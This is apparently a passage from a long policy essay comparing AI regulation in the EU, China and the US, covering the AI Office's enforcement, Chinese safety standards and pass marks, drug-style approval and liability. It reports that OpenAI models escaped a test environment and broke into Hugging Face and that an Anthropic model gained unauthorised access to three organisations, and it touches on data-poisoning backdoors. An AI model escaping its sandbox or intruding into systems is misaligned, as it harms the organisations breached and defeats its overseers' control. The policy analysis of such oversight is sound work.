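The person who monitors a risk should not also run the business activity that creates it. For example, a head of product who earned a bonus for launching early would be a poor judge of whether to delay the launch. Measure 8.2 calls for all four roles to have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture.

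An inspector can check whether a company has a chief risk officer, but the terms "appropriate" and "healthy" need interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code as lawyers usually do, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers proportionality and practice in other safety-critical industries. From these it derives priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

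Measure 8.1 gets most of the attention because, according to the report, it needs the most clarification. That is a little discouraging, since it is also the most concrete of the three measures, and assigning four jobs is a much clearer duty than having a good culture. The checklist should make compliance easier to inspect, but it also moves the duty from principle towards rule, and a company could tick every item while its chief risk officer had no real influence. To check for that influence, an inspector would have to read the minutes of a contested release decision and interview the people who were overruled.

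### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, were not on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. A year later, Bertuzzi reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that most leading Western developers had signed and that Meta remained the notable exception.

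A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. It must demonstrate compliance in some other way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information. A company therefore gains less by refusing to sign than it might seem, provided that the Commission follows up. Otherwise, the company avoids a good deal of work with few consequences.

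Industry critics in Bertuzzi's account, however, say the law slows innovation and makes companies hire lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi suggests that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets. That delay would be a small drawback if companies used the time for better testing, but it would bring no benefit if they spent it only on paperwork.

### Large powers and a small staff

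The AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the provider to meet its duties or reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

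EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if its model turns out to be safe, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

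Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff days before the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a similar figure from the New York Times, which put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. Thirty-six people can probably read the model reports of a dozen frontier developers and ask good questions about them. They are unlikely to be able to repeat many of the tests behind those reports, since one thorough evaluation can take a specialist team weeks.

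Bertuzzi reported that the Commission plans to draw on a panel of scientists and a pool of specialised AI safety firms because it competes with private companies for scarce staff. This follows the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who say that regulators can turn to independent experts until they have enough of their own. Their most important assumption, that regulators can judge companies' practices, therefore depends for now on outside experts.

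The Office has so few people that it has to choose what to look at, and its advisers disagree about what that should be. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Bertuzzi that it should not spend all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped that it would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, feared that the US administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American business, which could limit the Office's choices further.

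### The first requests for information

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers took effect. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the talks concerned hacking incidents involving the companies' models. That summer, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

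The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that providers had used that period to prepare their documentation and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers, which could alert its small staff to problems they would not find by reading reports.

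Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

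Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that some providers had received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request will receive another and can then face a fine.

In October, Virkkunen gave more detail about the safety questions, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin cites.

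The Commission asked for more information in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are more useful than asking whether a company has a framework, because the answers should show whether the framework led to any changes after it failed.

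Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In four months of enforcement, the Commission has asked several rounds of questions but has not fined a developer or announced a finding that one broke the rules.

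In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to enforce the rules strictly, using its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their concern about self-declaration seems right, and it applies even to who is covered. A company that underestimated its training computation could stay below the threshold, and the AI Office would have trouble noticing from outside.

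### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic might have an answer that does not depend on the quality of their safety work, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this exemption as the central question in both cases.

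Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews report.

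The Act's wording favours Scannell on the escape itself. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks out by accident is not supplying it to anyone. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion gives the Commission little support. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an unplanned break-in.

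The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. These duties would make little sense if a provider could ignore everything that happened before release. The Act's preamble also calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market. On this reading, the breach would be a failure to assess risks properly, and the escape would be evidence of that failure. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's thinking had suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

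That argument is stronger for a model that later goes on sale than for one that never does. According to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The preamble partly supports this. It excludes a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. A model that only helped researchers test ideas would probably be outside the Act, while one that a company relied on to run or build its commercial products might be covered. However, a preamble can only guide how a duty is interpreted and cannot create one.

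The Code's signatories have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary promise cannot extend the reach of the law. California's statute expressly requires large developers to report on risks from internal use, but its narrow definition of a critical safety incident left out the OpenAI hack. If the Commission fines either company, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine and would probably have to decide how far the testing exemption goes.

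## The view that detailed standards or official approval should come before release

In Europe, a developer can start selling a model without anyone's approval, and the Commission sent its first formal requests after models had already broken into other companies' systems. People who favor stricter regulation think this approach is too vague and too late. Some want the government to set detailed rules for developers, because inspectors can quickly check whether a company has followed a precise rule, and its lawyers have less room to argue about what the rule means. Others want developers to need permission before release, so that a regulator can act before any harm occurs. China does some of both, but a government could also enforce detailed rules without approving models, or require approval and withhold it on vague grounds.

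### What China requires before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final Interim Measures took effect that August. Some of the rules are substantive, such as the ban on generating content that incites the overthrow of the state. Others concern process and require developers to train on lawfully obtained data, get consent for personal information, and write clear rules for annotators, the people who label training data or rate a model's answers. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version requires them only to take effective measures to improve the data, which is more realistic because nobody can verify the accuracy of a large part of the internet.

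The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that builds a model and uses it only in-house. OpenAI and Anthropic may try to use the same gap in Europe.

Any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the company must file its algorithm with the central regulator and the generative service with the provincial one. The application for the service usually includes the company's own safety assessment, its annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. An app that just sends requests to a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration.

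Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, writes that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. Sheehan's reading seems closer to how the system works for a company that wants to offer its model to the public, because it cannot lawfully launch until the filing is complete. ChinaTalk also interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024, and found the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing". This weakens one of the best arguments for this kind of system, which is that companies know what they must do to comply.

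### How the national standards work

Three national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 supply much of the missing detail. The main one is GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so ignoring it is not automatically illegal. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing system, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it.

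The other two standards cover narrower subjects. *GB/T 45652-2025* (2025) covers data security in pre-training and fine-tuning, and incorporates older standards on personal information and network data. GB/T 45674, the *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), sets requirements for annotators, their instructions and the software they use. The main standard also has rules on both subjects. For example, no one may both label and review the same item, and a reviewer must approve every annotation meant to make the model safer.

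What sets the main standard apart from the European and Californian rules is its numbers:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample; assessors then review 10% of the company's records | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
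| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

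Suppose a company has a text-only chatbot and has written the minimum bank of 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 types of risk. It requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that fall under violations of socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14, which include leaking trade secrets and damaging someone's reputation. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870 questions.

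An assessor puts 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and reads the answers. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. Software then scores the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and again at least 90% must pass. The model must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it ought to answer. A model that misses any of these thresholds is non-compliant.

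Some of these requirements are cleverly designed. The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so a company cannot pass by putting a good filter around a poor model. It also cannot pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive, because the questions a general-purpose chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

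In Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, the pass marks for answers are performance-based rules and the instructions on annotation are technology-based. Both are much easier to inspect than a duty to have a healthy risk culture. But a model can meet a precise pass mark and still have a serious weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism or extremism, about 25 will appear in the sample, and the model could fail all 25 and still pass if it did well elsewhere. Luck also matters a little, since a model that would score 89% on the whole bank has roughly a 9% chance of reaching 90% in the manual check.

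The standard's numerical requirements also mostly cover things that are easy to count. Checking 4,000 items can reasonably estimate how much of a dataset is pornographic, but it would almost certainly miss a few hundred documents planted among a billion to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. For backdoors, the standard only requires companies to inspect their models regularly and deal with what they find, and the assessor checks that technical plans and records exist. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control, although some of these might fit under broad headings such as national security. The standard was written mainly to control content, and it is much more exact about content than about the severe risks that concern California and the EU.

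### Filings and penalties

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The system hasn't stopped companies from launching products. In September and October, 133 services completed the filing, or about two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but that pace suggests a fairly standard check more than a deep investigation of each model. The regulator's notice doesn't include the number of refusals, so it is hard to tell how often the check keeps a bad service off the market.

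Chinese officials punish companies for skipping required steps. In Shanghai, they found that several generative AI platforms had not carried out required security assessments and had produced pornographic and violent content, among other things. Some of the companies had to make corrections and suspend their services pending review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. This is the clearest public example of China enforcing a duty to follow a process. Other penalties concern the finished product. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the regulator penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. The regulator cited the Interim Measures among the rules they had broken.

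The same month, the regulator began a national campaign against AI abuses, including unfiled models, weak filters and deliberately corrupted training data. In the first stage, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and took down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The product total combines every kind of violation, so many of the products may have had nothing wrong with their development or filing. The campaign also involved private gatekeepers such as Huawei's app store, which began checking whether generative AI services had filed and whether they labelled their content.

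Approval before release can prevent only the problems that someone tests for beforehand. The Chinese government evidently does not think filing is enough by itself, and regulators continue to supervise services afterward. In September, they told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, some of China's leading chatbots, to examine their services and get better at blocking harmful content involving children. The Guangzhou news outlet Yangcheng Pai (羊城派) reported this in *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

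The stricter parts of the main standard may be difficult to enforce. For instance, it requires companies to obtain consent from everyone whose personal information appears in the training data, which would be a huge task for a model trained on the open web. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable such measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies produce new models.

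### Voluntary standards in the United States and Europe

Western standards for developing AI generally describe good practice without setting a pass mark. SP 800-218A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, adapts its general advice on secure software to generative AI. Under recommendation PW.3.1, developers should analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using them to train, test or fine-tune a model, and reduce the risks as necessary. These include some of the dangers that a sample of 4,000 items would miss. But NIST does not specify how many items to examine or how much poisoned data is too much, so two companies could follow the same recommendation with very different amounts of care.

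ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to the whole organisation. Clause 6.1.4 requires a company to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to document the results. A company can pay an accredited body to certify that it meets the standard. The certifier examines the management system, including policies, responsibilities and internal audits, so a certificate is useful evidence that the company is organised. It is weak evidence that the company's latest model is safe, because the certifier does not need to find out whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon.

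The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the AI Act. One draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management and went out for public comment in October 2025. It builds on Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to write down a strategy for complying with the law, including how they will handle changes to the system. Following a European standard will remain voluntary, but once the Commission has formally recognised one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. That could make the standard as hard to ignore as China's recommended standards. The draft is meant for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so it does not replace the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

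A developer could satisfy all three documents with a model that failed China's 90% test, because none of them sets a minimum score for a model's answers. A developer could also pass the Chinese test while neglecting much of what NIST recommends. A government that wanted detailed rules could combine the two approaches by making NIST's list of data risks compulsory and setting minimum test scores for the risks that can already be measured.

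### Approval on the model of drug regulation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told Congress in 2023 that it should create a system for AI like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what this would involve. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it.

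Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company runs expensive trials to the FDA's specifications because it cannot sell the drug without them. It also has a reason to be honest, because it will need approval for its next drug. That reason could be even stronger for AI developers, which release new models every few months and would constantly be seeking approval. A fine after the fact gives them much less reason to cooperate.

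Approval before release works for drugs because of conditions that took a long time to develop. One is a clearly defined product. A molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a fine-tuned model may or may not count as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell also emphasise the need for measurable risks, a regulator that can observe development and testing, and rules it can enforce.

**Measurable risk** is the condition that generative models meet least well. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to detect it. A trial with thousands of patients can estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Developers can test whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but these tests don't measure how likely anyone is to use it successfully for an attack. Testers also tend to look for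 dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Routine problems are easier to measure, so a regulator could already require a minimum score for refusing self-harm requests, much as China does for its own list of forbidden content.

**Observable development** is a more mixed case. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, and data centres and chip suppliers could help a government notice it. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper and easier to hide, and more efficient methods could let more developers build models with dangerous abilities. Even a regulator that knows a model exists may not see every test. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell,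 while the EU's evaluation unit has only a few dozen staff.

The timing of the veto also matters more for AI than for drugs. An unapproved drug does little harm on a shelf, but a company can already be using a model that is awaiting approval, and thieves could copy its weights. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before a requirement for approval at release would have applied. To prevent this, a regulator would need a say before the company trained the model or gave it access to tools, when there would be fewer test results to base a decision on.

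A government can realistically enforce a veto over a large company that keeps its model on its own servers and wants to sell access in the government's country. It can block the launch, or approve it and later order the company to switch the model off. A veto does not work on open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and a developer abroad can publish the weights without seeking approval. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international coordination would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

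So the conditions hold reasonably well for hosted models from a few large developers, except that the regulator would lack a good measure of the most serious risks. This is a major gap, because officials who cannot tell which models are too dangerous will either approve nearly everything or refuse useful models on little evidence. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They suggest that lighter rules on AI, such as reporting duties, could give regulators the knowledge they would need for an approval system. Drug regulation in the United States also developed in stages, as testing methods improved. The government gained powers to inspect and remove drugs in 1906, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962.

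They also point out that a catastrophe might happen before this gradual learning is finished. Someone who thinks that likely could reasonably prefer a crude veto now, even if it sometimes blocks a harmless model, while someone who thinks it unlikely will mainly object to the delays. A veto does not remove the need for later checks. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite looked at 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and found that the companies had completed only 26 of them five years later.

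### Whether standards can keep up

Critics often say that detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Defenders reply that governments can revise the rules. China's record offers some support for both sides.

The main Chinese standard went through several versions, starting with a draft in October 2023. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, followed in February 2024 and added a clause on the security of the hardware and software behind a model. The final national standard has more detail on personal data and copyright. Standards can therefore be revised, but the final version took effect 20 months after the February document, and the main pass marks did not change. During that time, developers moved from chatbots towards agents that use computers and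 take actions. A bank of questions about forbidden content is of little use for predicting what an agent will do with access to a company's network.

Chinese officials seem to recognise that their rules have to cover more risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new plan for AI standards that shows growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and loss of control. However, someone still has to invent tests for those risks.

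One smaller part of the standard is better at staying up to date. It sets a minimum size for each question bank but requires companies to update the questions at least once a month and the keyword list at least once a week, so a regulator can keep the rule for years while the content changes. This would be a good model for other countries, except that the company being tested writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. That is sensible engineering, but the instructions for building the banks do not require companies to keep the questions used for training separate from those used for the final check. A model could learn to handle familiar questions and still fail on slightly different ones.

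Different tests can also make a country's models look much less safe. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These results show why a regulator would want more than one set of tests, although they came out before the national standard took effect and do not prove that a model can pass one set and fail another.

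An independent body could improve the test by writing new questions and keeping them secret until the test is given, as school examiners do. This would make memorising answers much harder. It would also move most of the work from the company to the examiner, who would need enough skilled staff to keep inventing difficult questions as the models improved.

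## The view that uses and harms should be regulated instead of development

Supporters of this view would regulate what people use AI for, as Colorado does for decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Developers would be mostly free to decide how to train and test their models. Even a well-staffed examiner has to test a model before anyone knows what people will do with it, and supporters see this as a weakness of the laws in California, the EU and China.

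### Why rules on the model tend to be shallow

Wang and colleagues compare generative AI with predictive AI, meaning single-purpose models such as those for credit scoring. Governments designed many of their tools for regulating AI, including impact assessments and bias audits, for predictive models. Four differences between the two kinds of model make these tools less effective for generative AI.

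The most important is generality. Predictive models for different jobs raise similar worries, whereas the uses of a generative model have little in common except technical facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A rule meant to cover every use therefore regulates those facts and leaves out the details that make a particular use risky. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A duty to test every large model, for example, would apply to both a law firm's assistant and a school's tutor, but passing the test would reveal little about whether the assistant leaks clients' secrets or the tutor suits nine-year-olds.

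Generative models are also harder to test because they have no single purpose, and Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, on this ground. The bill would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, although much of the harm depends on how people use the model and which safeguards surround it.

Generative AI raises new legal questions too. Its output can infringe copyright, defame someone, imitate a relative's voice in a scam or help someone build a weapon. Each problem has its own body of law and its own experts, and the people drafting a single AI law could easily overlook those experts.

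Finally, several companies may stand between the developer and the person who gets hurt. The developer cannot foresee most uses of its model, and courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm. This is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues still don't want to excuse developers, because developers control the core model and have great market power.

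These arguments are convincing for everyday harms. They are less convincing for the most dangerous abilities, because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in any product a company builds on it, unless someone removes or blocks the ability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that a frontier model's abilities can be a threat whatever its intended use. A test for those abilities would be shallow in Wang and colleagues' sense but still worth running.

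### How a rule on technique can backfire

Another problem is that companies can switch to methods the rules don't cover. European law on genetically modified crops targets recombinant DNA technology, which combines DNA from different sources. According to Wang and colleagues, seed companies responded by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops can have the same profitable traits, but they avoid the rules and may be just as risky or riskier. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls this kind of workaround "perverse innovation".

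Breeders were using radiation long before the EU wrote its law, so they did not invent the method to avoid it. But an AI developer could avoid a law that counted only training computation by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by letting the model compute for longer each time someone used it. Neither change would necessarily make the model safer.

Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself if three conditions hold:

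- Rules on uses and results are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The rule's benefits outweigh its harms.

One candidate is a duty to build filters into image generators to block sexual images of real people. The harm is immediate, easy to inflict and hard to undo, although people have found ways around existing filters. Wang and colleagues also think that catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, call for rules that apply before any harm occurs. This is a large concession because California's SB 53 is mostly about weapons, serious crimes by AI and loss of control, so much of it could plausibly meet the three conditions. The EU's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights would be less likely to meet them, since laws on discrimination and privacy already cover many of those risks.

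### Defending the places where harm happens

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI, with an exception for rules that make developers more transparent. They start from different premises, expecting AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and doubting that it will become an uncontrollable superintelligence.

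Their main argument is that a harmful request often looks harmless. A criminal planning a phishing attack might ask one model to collect public information about a company's staff and another to write a friendly, persuasive email. A marketing department could ask for the same things, so a model that refused them to stop the criminal would also be useless to the marketers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better because they apply where the attack takes place, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

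Wang and colleagues apply the same thinking to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, license researchers and secure laboratories. But they warn that AI could weaken these barriers, for instance by finding a way to use ingredients that nobody controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that restricting access to powerful models can gain only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. They accept that some restrictions might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are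 poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it. This is a serious problem for their strategy, because improving security at thousands of hospitals may be harder than supervising a dozen developers.

### Making developers pay

Liability, the main form of outcome regulation, is attractive when developers know more than the government. The developer chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail, so no official has to work out which tests are best. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that tort law, which determines when an injured person can make someone else pay, should do more than fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk, and liability makes the developer bear that risk too.

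Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains the two main liability rules. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way.

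Either rule can give a company good reason to be careful, but negligence is harder for courts to apply because they have to decide how much care was enough. Courts can require more care than is usual in an industry. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that AI companies' published safety commitments could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove what went wrong inside the company, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the complexity of AI can make this impossible. When American courts faced a similar difficulty with defective products in the mid-twentieth century, they reduced or removed the need to prove negligence.

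Strict liability also affects how often a company does something risky. Suppose a careful developer expects to earn $5 million from releasing a model that will cause, on average, $10 million of harm to other people. Under a negligence rule, it pays for none of that harm and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't release the model.

People can already sue AI companies under existing law, as California is doing to OpenAI. Several senators from both parties have proposed going further by making both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. By contrast, *A Framework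 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends rewarding developers who join a private oversight scheme with protection from tort suits over users' misuse.

### A developer that cannot pay

As Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, liability works much less well when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Someone with $30,000 has no more to lose from causing $100,000 of harm than from causing $30,000.

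The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a start-up with $500 million in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. For $20 million, it could run better tests and add safeguards that would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected cost:

| | Without the precautions | With the precautions | Saving |
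|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Expected liability for the start-up | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |

The precautions would benefit society far more than they cost, but the start-up would be spending $20 million to save $450,000. If money were its only concern, it would skip them, even under strict liability. A company would need about $22 billion in assets before the precautions paid for themselves, or about $20 billion under negligence, because a company that takes them is then not liable at all. Real companies also care about their reputations, and their managers don't want to cause a disaster, so their incentive is probably stronger in practice, but the start-up's would have to be more than 40 times stronger to justify the expense.

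Compulsory insurance could help. The start-up would not buy full cover voluntarily, because nearly all of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge about $100 million without the precautions and $10 million with them, so the start-up would have good reason to pay for the tests. But if the insurer can't tell whether the tests were any good, it will charge the same price either way, and the start-up will again have little reason to be careful. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is also not a substitute for liability, because a company has nothing to insure unless it is liable for the harm it causes.

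*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims or the public have to bear any losses above it. Shavell (2005) examined another option, requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. In this example the minimum would have to be around $22 billion, which would exclude almost every start-up.

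### Harms that lawsuits reach too late or not at all

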